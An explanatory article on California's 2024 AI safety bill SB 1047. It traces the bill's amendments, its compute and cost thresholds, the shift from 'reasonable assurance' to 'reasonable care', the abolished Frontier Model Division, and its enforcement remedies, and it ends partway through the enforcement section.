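# How California's SB 1047 was amended in 2024: which objections to an AI risk bill were met, and why it was vetoed

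## The bill and its path through the legislature

SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. He represents San Francisco, where the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic are based (Los Angeles Times, 2024). The legislature amended the bill ten times, under pressure from companies, investors, researchers and members of Congress, and both chambers passed it in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

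In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and a "sponsor" is an outside organisation that campaigns for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a nonprofit that works on AI risk; Economic Security California Action, a group critical of the power of large technology companies; and Encode Justice, a youth-led AI policy group. Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern were coauthors. Trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill.

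### Which models and which harms

The bill would not have affected most AI developers, because its duties applied only to "covered models". The enrolled text, the final version that went to the governor, defined these as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered some models made by fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on additional data. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, produced a new covered model.

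The bill's rules for data centres applied to computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. In its June 2024 analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) called the models in question "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist."

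The two conditions would have diverged as cloud computing became cheaper. A cost of $100 million for 10^26 operations is one dollar per 10^18 operations. At any lower price, a developer could have passed the computing threshold and still fallen outside the bill. From 2027, a state body, the Government Operations Agency, could have reset the computing threshold by regulation, but it could not have changed the $100 million floor, which would have been adjusted only for inflation.

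"Critical harm" was the bill's term for the catastrophes it aimed to prevent. The definition had four parts:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
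- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

In each case, a covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, had to cause or "materially enable" the harm. The enrolled text excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. For example, a developer would not have been responsible for harm a reader caused using information that its chatbot repeated from a public textbook.

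### What a developer would have had to do

Before training a model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, and had to be able to shut it down promptly, along with any copies under the developer's control. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for and prevent critical harm. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it, address the ways people might modify the model after training, and state the conditions that would trigger a shutdown. Senior staff had to be responsible for carrying it out. The developer would publish the protocol with redactions for trade secrets, public safety and legally confidential information, and the state Attorney General could ask for the full version.

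Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records of the tests detailed enough for others to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The same rules applied before the developer itself used a model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance.

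The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as the bill was called at its introduction, barred developers from starting training while an unreasonable risk of this kind remained. The enrolled text has no such ban, and its prohibition starts at use or release, which is a large difference for a company deciding whether to spend $100 million on a training run.

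The developer had to review its protocol and safeguards each year. From 1 January 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor each year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report. A chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the Attorney General. The first statement was due within 30 days of the model's first use or release. Each statement had to include an assessment of the risk of critical harm even if the developer followed the protocol.

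The bill required the developer to report an incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours, even if no one had been hurt. Theft of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) would qualify if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and so would a model acting without a user's request or a serious failure of the controls on it.

Besides regulating developers, the bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It would also have protected employees from retaliation if they told the state about dangers, allowed the Attorney General to sue over violations, and directed a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others.

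### Twelve versions in seven months

Under the early bill, a developer had to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a "hazardous capability". A model had such a capability if someone could use it to cause one of the listed catastrophes much more easily than without it. A developer that could exclude this possibility certified this under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. The February text called this finding a "positive safety determination". In the California Legislature's text of 16 April it became a "limited duty exemption", which developers could choose whether to seek. By the end of June the exemption had been removed, and developers had the full set of duties for every covered model.

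LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve printed versions of the bill, and the action history on the legislation-tracking site FastDemocracy (2024) shows how each set of changes entered it.

| Version (2024) | Route | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduction | First text: a computing threshold with no cost floor, the positive safety determination, and a new state office, the Frontier Model Division |
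| 20 March | Author | New definition of an AI model; leniency for developers who report a good-faith error |
| 8 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | Deletes the words "in 2024" from the 10^26 threshold |
| 16 April | Author | Turns the determination into an optional exemption; "Systems Act" becomes "Models Act" |
| 30 April | Author | Leaves the computing threshold and the exemption's test as they were |
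| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | Leaves both alone again; the Senate passes this text |
| 5 June | Author | Adds the $100 million floor; replaces "reasonably exclude" with "reasonable assurance"; sets a first limit on fine-tuning |
| 20 June | Assembly privacy committee | Abolishes the exemption; puts a Board of Frontier Models above the Division; adds outside audits from 2028 |
| 3 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | Keeps the Division and the reasonable assurance standard |
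| 19 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | Drops the Division and the perjury penalty; changes the legal standard to reasonable care |
| 22 August | Assembly floor | Last changes to the wording before the final votes |
| 3 September | Enrolment | Final text as both chambers passed it |

The deletion on 8 April removed words that had been left in by mistake during an earlier redraft, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's (2024) analysis of the bill. In the 5 June text, the California Legislature made more substantial changes. It struck out a clause that had extended the bill to any model performing as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As training methods became cheaper, that clause would have brought more and more developers under the bill.

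The amendments also strengthened the bill in some ways. The privacy committee said that its June amendments would "clarify and strengthen" the bill, and abolishing the exemption removed one way for developers to avoid the bill's requirements. Audits were to begin in 2028 under the June version, but in 2026 under the enrolled text.

### How an amendment gets into a California bill

A bill's author can change it without winning a vote on the bill. The committee holding the bill sends it to the floor with the author's amendments, the chamber adopts them, and the bill returns to committee for its hearing. Wiener amended SB 1047 this way four times. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that the June changes were meant to address concerns from industry groups.

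Policy committees examine a bill's subject matter and can make amendments a condition of approval. SB 1047 went through two of these committees in each chamber: Judiciary and Governmental Organization in the Senate, then Privacy and Consumer Protection and Judiciary in the Assembly. All except Governmental Organization amended it.

Appropriations committees review the cost of bills. They put expensive bills on a "suspense file" and later decide on them in bulk, releasing some, amending others and letting the rest die. SB 1047 went onto the file in each chamber, on 6 May and 7 August, and came off it amended both times. Members can also amend a bill on the floor. If the second chamber changes a bill, the first must agree to the changes, a step called concurrence.

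An amendment's formal route through the legislature does not reliably show who wanted it. The August amendments formally came from a fiscal committee, but the bill's campaign site published them as the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* and credited talks with industry, academic and open-source groups. To find out whose objection an amendment answered, one has to read the letters and statements that came before it.

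### The votes

The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), which lists how each member voted. But Senator Scott Wiener's press release that day, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gave the result as 49–15, and a count of 41–9 has also appeared in print.

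The other two figures probably have innocent explanations. Wiener's count adds up to 64 votes, as the journal's does, so the only difference is one member counted on the other side. Forty-one votes is a bare majority in an 80-seat chamber, so someone probably took that count before everyone had voted.

On 29 August the Senate concurred by 30 votes to 9, according to FastDemocracy's action history, though Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gives the vote as 29 to 9. Opposition had grown from one vote to nine over the summer, even though Wiener had made substantial concessions. The tallies don't show why, but lobbying against the bill had become much louder by August, and some senators may have been responding to that as much as to the text.

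### Three tests for an amendment

Whether the amendments met the objections is really three questions, and the answers can differ for the same provision.

Amendments on 16 April renamed the positive safety determination and made it optional, but a developer who wanted the exemption still had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. This did very little for anyone who thought that standard impossible to meet. The standard was changed seven weeks later.

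Whether an amendment met an objection depends on the objector's reason. Two people might both call the bill "too broad" for different reasons. The $100 million floor is a good answer to someone who fears that the bill will cover small companies, but it does nothing for someone who thinks the state should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the models alone.

The trade associations were still on the privacy committee's list of opponents on 18 June, thirteen days after the cost floor was added to the bill. This is weak evidence that their position had not changed, because such lists are based on letters that may predate the latest version. A dated statement about the amended text would be stronger evidence. An objector that stayed opposed after getting the change it asked for probably had other objections too, but continued opposition is to be expected if it got only part of that change.

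## From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Every version of SB 1047 set a standard for how sure a developer must be that its model was safe, and the legislature changed that standard three times. The standard became easier to meet. It also shifted from what a model could do to how much risk it posed, and finally to how carefully the developer had behaved.

The table gives the bill's operative words. The early wording comes from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April. The June wording comes from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), which shows the old and new text together. The last row follows the enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

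| Version (2024) | Operative words | What the standard applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | The model's abilities |
| 16 April | The same words, now the test for an optional exemption | The model's abilities |
| 5 June | "provide reasonable assurance" that the model has no hazardous capability | The model's abilities |
| 20 June | A protocol that "provides reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The model's risk |
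| August, and enrolled bill | "take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that poses such a risk | The developer's conduct |

### The positive safety determination and the exemption

"Reasonably exclude the possibility" was a demanding standard, and the rest of the definition made it stricter. The developer had to rule out hazardous capabilities and, to leave a "reasonable margin for safety", anything close to them. This included capabilities that emerged only when outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring them out. A company therefore had to vouch, before training a model, for versions of it that other people might later make.

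A developer that could not do this could still train the model under the bill's main duties. It had to test the model after training and could claim the exemption if the results were good enough.

The 5 June text lowered the bar to "reasonable assurance", which it defined only by saying that the phrase "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". It also gave developers one practical way to judge a model in advance, by comparing it with an existing one. A planned model qualified for exemption if it would score lower on the relevant benchmarks, and be no more capable in general, than a model that was already exempt or a smaller one that clearly had no hazardous capabilities. This would have suited companies training large models that were some way behind the leading ones.

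A developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the full duties. Otherwise, the claim was unreasonable if the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. A problem was foreseeable if, by the time of release, another developer of a comparable model, or a standards or testing body of the kind named in the bill, had identified it. Neither the June amendments nor the enrolled text has a rule this exact.

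### The catch-22 complaint

The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of industry associations against the bill, argued that a developer has to train a model "in a controlled environment" and test it to find out what it can do, but that the bill barred training until the developer had made the determination. The coalition said this put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" and stopped them from training frontier models at all.

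The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the coalition had misread the text. A developer had to decide *whether* it could make the determination, and "no" was an acceptable answer. The committee thought most developers would probably answer no and then train their models with the safeguards in place.

The committee was right about the text, and the April amendments made its point clearer by making the exemption optional. The Chamber still repeated its complaint in June, in almost the same words but with updated terms. The early bill did come closer to the problem the Chamber described, because it banned developers from starting training while an unreasonable risk remained. A developer without the exemption therefore had to judge that risk before the model existed.

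The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed with the Chamber about timing, finding it confusing that developers had to assess a model before training it. The committee also thought it made "little sense" to exempt some advanced models completely when the bill assumed that those above the computing threshold were inherently risky. For both reasons it abolished the exemption, which the Chamber had complained developers could not obtain.

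This change met the complaint with a stricter rule that gave every developer of a covered model the full set of duties. The leading companies probably lost little, because a model more capable than any before it had no harmless predecessor to compare it with, so its developer could have claimed the exemption only after training, if at all. The change mattered more to companies training weaker models above the threshold.

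The same amendments also made two changes in developers' favour. They removed the ban on starting training as well as the exemption, which took away the main basis for the catch-22 complaint. They also ended a duty to implement all "covered guidance", a category that included industry best practices. In April the coalition had objected that it was unclear what would count as a best practice, and suggested waiting for the federal AI Safety Institute to finish its standards. From June the bill only required developers to consider guidance from such bodies.

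The June text solved only part of the timing problem. Before training a model, a developer still had to identify in its protocol the "specific tests and test results" that would be enough for reasonable assurance, which meant deciding what scores would show that a model was safe before it existed.

The August amendments removed this requirement. The protocol now had to describe a testing procedure, and the developer would record the specific tests and results before release, "as and when reasonably possible". The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained that testing can be iterative, so developers may not be able to specify the tests at the start. The enrolled text also clarified that training a model and reasonably evaluating it did not trigger the duties that applied before use. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, analyzed the August text in *Guide to SB 1047*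 (2024). He took this wording as a guard against another catch-22, since a developer cannot assess a model without running it.

### What the law already required

The standard the legislature adopted in August was already part of California law. Under section 1714(a) of the state's Civil Code, people are responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person. AI companies are not exempt. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), published three months before the amendments, explains that a developer may have to pay damages if its system causes physical harm or property damage and it was negligent in developing, storing or releasing that system. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls ordinary negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly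 applies to AI developers.

A person who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a legally recognised injury. The dispute is usually about breach. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, the law professor Bryan Choi (2024) writes that courts would ask what a reasonably prudent developer would have done. A company therefore could not excuse itself by saying it did not know about a common technique, but it would not have to use research so new that few others had adopted it. Following industry practice would help its case but would not settle it, because a court can find that a whole industry is too lax.

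Under negligence law, there is no claim without an injury. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a traffic ticket but has not committed the tort of negligence. SB 1047 applied negligence law's standard of "reasonable care" to things a developer had to do before anyone was hurt. In the enrolled text, the standard applies to five duties, from designing the tests to making sure that investigators could trace a model's actions back to it.

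The August text also listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, all of them "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol and its implementation were inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm.

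Anthropic had asked for a clause of this kind. Developers could have been compared with one another because the bill required them to publish their protocols. A company that ignored a danger all its rivals tested for would have had trouble justifying the omission. But no single factor was decisive, so a developer could not have excused a poor protocol just by showing that everyone else's was as poor.

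Ramakrishnan describes how, under ordinary liability, the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating new risks and disclosing what they find. SB 1047 would have required developers to investigate, and the last factor would have let a thorough investigation count in their favour.

### A missed capability under both standards

Suppose a company trains a covered model and tests it thoroughly for its ability to help with cyberattacks. Outside experts try to get attack plans out of it and fail, and the company releases the model. Eight months later, criminals discover that the model gives precise, working instructions for shutting down a power grid once they connect it to a particular software tool. Their attack causes $800 million of damage, which is a critical harm if an ordinary person could not reasonably have found the instructions elsewhere. The attack alone would not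 mean that the company had broken the law under either standard.

Under the June text, the Attorney General's most direct argument would have been that the protocol did not provide reasonable assurance. The model had produced the test results that the company had specified as sufficient, and it was dangerous anyway, so the Attorney General would have said the tests were insufficient. The company would have answered that a court should judge its assurance by what it knew at the time, and that the bill did not require even practical certainty.

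The company would have had the better argument, since otherwise every critical harm would prove a violation. But it could not have been sure of winning, because the bill never stated what reasonable assurance *was*, and the phrase had far less case law behind it than reasonable care.

Under the August text, the question would have been whether a reasonable developer would have done something different. The company's thorough testing would be evidence in its favour, so the Attorney General would look for a precaution that the company should have taken. If two competitors had already tested their models with the same kind of tool, or a well-known paper had described the technique, the comparison with other developers would count against the company. If nobody in the field had thought of testing that way, the Attorney General would probably lose.

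To collect a penalty for the damage, the Attorney General would have to show that the company violated the law and that the violation caused the damage. In this case, that would mean showing that the missing test would have revealed the capability, and that the company would then have fixed the model or held it back.

An electricity company suing for its own losses under existing negligence law would face the same problem, and the developer would also blame the criminals. van der Merwe and colleagues write that, under the modern trend, a third party's misuse excuses the defendant only if it was unforeseeable, though some courts may refuse to hear such cases at all. Public warnings from AI companies make it harder for a developer to call misuse unforeseeable, and a published protocol with a chapter on cyberattacks would have made it harder still.

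The enrolled bill's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm did not mention reasonable care. Read literally, it would have applied to a company that had tested its model well and still missed the danger. A court might have avoided this result by judging the risk on what the company could have known, which is close to a reasonable care test. The legislature had softened this ban too. In June it covered an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause or enable a critical harm, and the enrolled text changed this to a risk that it "will" cause or materially enable one.

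### Did the change weaken the bill?

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, concluded that reasonable assurance "likely required a higher standard of care", but that reasonable care has centuries of precedent behind it. The expected result of the change was less rigour about safety and more legal certainty. Mowshowitz also called the new standard "more relaxed".

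Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, disagreed. In *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real* (2024), he called the two standards "functionally identical" and said the amendment guarded against judges who might have read the old wording too strictly.

The power-grid case gives Werbach some support, since a developer with good tests would probably have done equally well under either version. The standards lead to different results when nobody knows how to test well. If even the best available tests detected a dangerous capability only half the time, a developer that ran them and did everything its competitors did would have a good claim to have taken reasonable care in its testing. But it would have struggled to comply with the June text, which required a protocol that provided reasonable assurance before the developer could train the model, because tests that miss the capability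 half the time provide little assurance.

So the old standard was stricter where the science was weakest, which is also where a safety rule matters most. The gap is narrower than this suggests, because reasonable care can also require a company to hold back a model it cannot evaluate, and the amended bill still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. But by Werbach's own account, some judges might have read the earlier phrase as a stronger obligation, and the amendment removed that possibility. Werbach's essay is not a fully reliable guide to the final text, since it also credits the amended bill with a limited duty exemption that the legislature had removed in June.

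Opponents had said the bill would require developers to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe, and researchers at Caltech wrote in a letter that this degree of confidence was "virtually impossible". But as Brookings points out, the bill at that time already stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. Brookings thinks the misreading probably helped to get the phrase removed. If so, Wiener gave up a somewhat stricter standard to answer an objection to a requirement that was not in the bill.

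Some critics thought neither standard went far enough. In May, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) argued in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* that developers of frontier models should be strictly liable for the harm those models cause, meaning liable however careful they have been. Under that rule, the company in the power-grid case would have to pay no matter how good its tests were.

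The remaining criticism is that "reasonable care" means too little in a field without settled practices. The Senate Judiciary Committee had worried in April that the bill might be hard to interpret because so many of its standards used the word "reasonable". After the August amendments, *California's SB 1047 moves closer to changing the AI landscape*, from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, called reasonableness standards "notoriously tricky to define". The policy writer Dean Ball similarly wrote in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that lawyers have struggled to build negligence cases over software in general because the standard of care is hard to specify.

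Choi gives the fullest version of this argument, although Choi favours negligence liability and saw SB 1047 as a step towards it. A reasonableness standard works well when a community broadly agrees on how to behave. Software developers have argued for decades about what counts as good practice, with little evidence that any one approach is safer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, notes in its AI risk management framework a lack of consensus on how to measure risk.

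Choi suggests that the rule for doctors and lawyers might suit AI better. Doctors and lawyers are liable only if they depart from an established custom of their profession, and they may follow a respectable minority school. The factor comparing a developer with its peers moved SB 1047 partly toward this rule. But Choi also sees reason to expect agreement on AI practices, because there are few commercial developers and they use similar methods.

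Reasonable assurance had less precedent behind it than reasonable care, so vagueness is no argument for going back to it. A veto would not solve the problem either, because the duty of care in the Civil Code applies to AI developers anyway, without a list of factors to explain it. The objection is stronger when it concerns timing. In an ordinary negligence case, the court decides after an accident what the defendant should have done. SB 1047 would have required a company to work this out beforehand, and a senior officer to sign a statement that it had complied. Courts would have been slow to clarify the standard. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a tort case can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and that most viable claims settle before then. In the meantime, developers would have had to rely on government guidance and one another's published protocols.

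## The Frontier Model Division, enlarged in June and removed in August

Until August, SB 1047 would have created a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee the companies that develop covered models. The bill's February text placed it in the Department of Technology, which oversees the state's own IT projects. Developers would have sent the Division their safety and security protocols, annual certificates of compliance and reports of safety incidents. The Division would have reviewed the certificates and published a summary of its findings. It would also have issued safety guidance and advised the Attorney General on possible violations, but it could not have sued or fined anyone. Fees from developers would have covered its costs.

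In this first version, developers had to implement "covered guidance," which included the Division's guidance. Their protocols also had to meet any further criteria the Division set. The Division could in effect have written safety rules for the industry by issuing guidance.

### The June amendments

People who thought the bill's oversight was too weak pressed for a larger Division. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee suggested that Wiener might "bolster" the role of the Division and the Attorney General, perhaps by requiring audits. Under the early bill, companies had to use outside auditors only "as appropriate". The committee quoted the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, which objected that big technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". The institute proposed that the Division audit developers itself, or that the bill require audits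 by outside firms the Division had certified.

In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended the bill so that, from 1 January 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from a private auditor accredited by the Division before using or releasing a covered model. The bill had included an accreditation scheme since February, but developers had not been required to use it. The committee denied that the bill created a "state-sponsored licensing regime", but requiring a certificate before release came close to licensing by private auditors.

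The committee also gave the Division power over which models the bill covered. Earlier in June, the Division's job was to issue guidance on the definition of a covered model. Now it would reset the computing thresholds by regulation every year from 2027. The committee thought the 10^26 figure might prove too high, because the leading models of the time had used about a tenth as much computing power, and better data and designs might one day make a model trained with that amount dangerous. The figure might also prove too low, and the Division would then waste time on harmless models.

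The committee had more serious doubts about the rule on fine-tuning. The original developer stayed responsible for a modified model until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the threshold for a new model. But according to OpenAI, a model's behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of a model that others had altered so much, and it wanted the Division to be able to change the threshold as new evidence emerged.

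These new powers would have let the Division decide which companies the law applied to and how strictly to enforce it. The committee therefore put a five-member Board of Frontier Models above it to make its work more transparent and accountable. The governor would have appointed three members, one each from academia, the AI industry and the open-source community, all subject to Senate confirmation. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed one each. The committee also moved the Division from the Department of Technology to that department's parent body, the Government Operations Agency.

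The June amendments weakened the Division in one respect by making its guidance non-binding and removing its power to set extra criteria for protocols. The California Legislature's text of 3 July also removed the certificate. A developer had to hire an auditor every year from 2028 but no longer needed the auditor's approval to release a model. The Division lost its power to accredit auditors and would only have issued guidance on how to conduct an audit.

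### The case against a new office

Anthropic (2024) objected to the Division in a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It called the mandate "broad yet vague" because the state would have to define standards in a fast-moving field that had no established practices. It also argued that the new officials would lack firsthand experience of developing frontier models, and that the Division, depending on its "opinions or political agenda", might harm startups and independent developers as well as the largest companies. Anthropic asked the legislature to abolish the Division and to let the Government Operations Agency raise the computing threshold, but not lower it.

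In a July note for businesses, the law firm Orrick (2024) said the bill was unlikely to affect most of them, but warned that the Division's annual review of the definition could extend the law to more companies.

Some of this was out of date by July. Developers no longer had to follow the Division's guidance, and the Division had lost its influence over who could act as an auditor. It could not change the $100 million cost floor for newly trained models.

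The fear for startups was better founded for fine-tuning, because the July text set no minimum cost there. The Division could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold until a small company adapting someone else's covered model became a "developer" with the full set of duties, though it would have had to justify the change by the risk of critical harm.

### Where each power went

The August amendments abolished the Division. The table follows its main powers from the 3 July text to the enrolled text.

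| The Division's power in July | After August | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the computing thresholds from 2027 | Government Operations Agency | Needs the Board's approval; fine-tuning gains a $10 million cost floor |
| Issue safety guidance | Government Operations Agency | Needs the Board's approval; developers must consider it |
| Issue guidance on audits | Government Operations Agency | Becomes binding regulations, with the Board's approval |
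| Review compliance certificates and publish a summary | Attorney General | Receives "statements" instead; no duty to review or summarise them |
| Receive incident reports and publish anonymised versions | Attorney General | The 72-hour deadline stays; no duty to publish |
| Request customer records from computing clusters | Attorney General | Already had the same right |
| Receive full safety and security protocols | Public reporting | Developers publish redacted copies; the Attorney General can request full ones |
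| Receive audit reports | Public reporting | Same arrangement as for protocols |
| Advise the Attorney General on violations | Dropped | |
| Charge fees | Dropped | The fund that would have held them goes too |
| Propose model jury instructions | Dropped | The bill itself now lists considerations for judging reasonable care |
| Advise on AI-related states of emergency | Dropped | |
| Appoint an open-source advisory committee | Dropped | The open-source community keeps its seat on the Board |

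The August amendments removed the Division as a separate office, along with its income, and left its rule-making work with the Government Operations Agency, which the Division had been part of since June. The mandate for safety guidance stayed almost word for word, including the authority to spell out "more specific components of, or requirements under" a developer's duties.

The Board stayed and grew from five members to nine. Under the California Legislature's enrolled text, the governor would have appointed five of them, subject to Senate confirmation: members from industry and the open-source community, and experts in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Speaker would have appointed two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee the other two members. The Board had supervised the Division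 in the June version, and now it would have had to approve any regulation or guidance before it took effect.

The state's power over audits increased. The agency would have issued binding rules to ensure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of the process, consistent with guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Auditors would have had access to unredacted material. Their reports would have had to assess the developer's compliance and internal controls, list any violations and recommend improvements. An auditor who broke the rules deliberately or recklessly would have risked civil penalties of up to $10 million in total for related violations.

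Audits now started in 2026, but the agency had until 1 January 2027 to issue its first rules. Until it did, auditors might have had to work from only the bill's list of what an audit report must contain and the best practices of their profession.

The August amendments changed who would see a developer's safety protocol. Under the July text, the Division would have received every protocol in full, and any changes within ten business days, while the public would have received the Division's summary of the compliance certificates. Under the enrolled text, developers would instead have published redacted copies of their protocols, with 30 days to publish a material change. Outside researchers and rival companies could have compared the protocols, but no official would have had the job of reading them all.

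### How much the August change conceded

The bill's sponsors presented the change as a concession. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written by Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, attributed it to feedback from people who "worried about excessive institutional overhead". Wiener said in a statement that day that the amendments had addressed the "core concerns" of Anthropic and many others in the industry (quoted in Crouse, 2024, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*).

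Removing the Division largely met the complaint about overhead, since the state would no longer have had to set up and staff it and developers would not have paid for it. It did much less for anyone who objected to the powers themselves, because what Calvin called the Division's "three most important responsibilities" went to the Government Operations Agency. The bill would also still have created a new state body, the Board, which Newsom's veto message mentioned when summarising the bill.

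The amendments did little to address the regulator's lack of experience. The Government Operations Agency had no more experience building frontier models than the Division would have had. The Board's new experts and the requirement to stay consistent with federal guidance would have helped. But Board members could not have a financial interest in any company the Board regulated. This sensible rule would probably have excluded everyone then working for a developer of covered models, the people with the most relevant experience.

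The protection against political use was also weak. Under the enrolled text, Board members were not to take instructions from anyone, but whoever appointed them could dismiss them at any time. The governor would have appointed five of the nine members, keeping the majority the governor had when the Board had five members and three were the governor's appointees. A governor who wanted stricter or looser rules could have replaced members who disagreed, although the Senate would have had to confirm their successors.

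The cost limits did more to restrain the agency. Mowshowitz argued that in practice it could only have raised the thresholds, because he expected 10^26 operations to cost less than $100 million by 2027. At 50 cents per 10^18 operations, for example, $100 million pays for 2 × 10^26. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would then cover no additional models, since any model trained with fewer than 2 × 10^26 operations would fall below the $100 million minimum. Raising it to 10^27 would exempt every newly trained model that cost between $100 million and $500 million.

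The argument is weaker for fine-tuning. The $10 million floor makes the computing threshold irrelevant only when computing costs less than about 33 cents per 10^18 operations. At 50 cents, the agency could still have widened the law by lowering the fine-tuning threshold from 3 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 operations, but it could not have extended the law to a company that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning. The floor would therefore have met the best-founded part of the objection even if the Division had survived.

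In a letter to the Speaker of the Assembly on 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited the amendments with adding "flexibility and clarity" but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Two days later, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom. It was more positive overall but worried that the agency's rules for auditors might bring back some of the enforcement Anthropic had opposed.

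Other people thought the state should have a larger role. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, one contributor called it unrealistic to expect AI companies to decide on their own safety measures and predicted that a government body would end up writing the rules.

For anyone who shared that view, the August amendments had a serious drawback. Under the July text, one office would have set the thresholds, written the guidance, received the incident reports and reviewed the compliance certificates. The enrolled text split these jobs between the Government Operations Agency and the Attorney General, and did not require the Attorney General to pass any information on to the agency. The agency could have read what companies published, but would have had no right of its own to the unredacted versions. Critics had complained that the Division would know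 too little about frontier models to regulate them well, and the amendments would have given its successor less information than the Division would have had.

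## Penalties and court orders before any harm has occurred

Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have enforced the rules by suing developers, and abolishing the Frontier Model Division left that power in place. Before the August amendments, a developer that broke the rules could have been fined millions of dollars even if its model had hurt nobody. The amendments removed such fines for most violations that had caused no harm. They also made it easier for a court to order a developer to change its behaviour.

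### The July and enrolled texts compared

When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill in June, Wiener agreed to work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee to restructure its enforcement scheme. The Legislature printed a new scheme on 3 July. The table compares it with the one in the enrolled text. In the table, "harm" means death or bodily harm to another person, harm to property, or theft or misappropriation of property.

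| Remedy | 3 July text | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty on a developer | For any violation from 2026: up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then up to 30% | Same percentages and start date, but only if the violation causes harm or is an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| Injunction | Only if the model has caused harm or is an imminent risk or threat to public safety | No such condition |
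| Shutdown or deletion of a model | Named as possible orders, on the same condition as other injunctions | Not named |
| Damages, including punitive damages | Available | Available |
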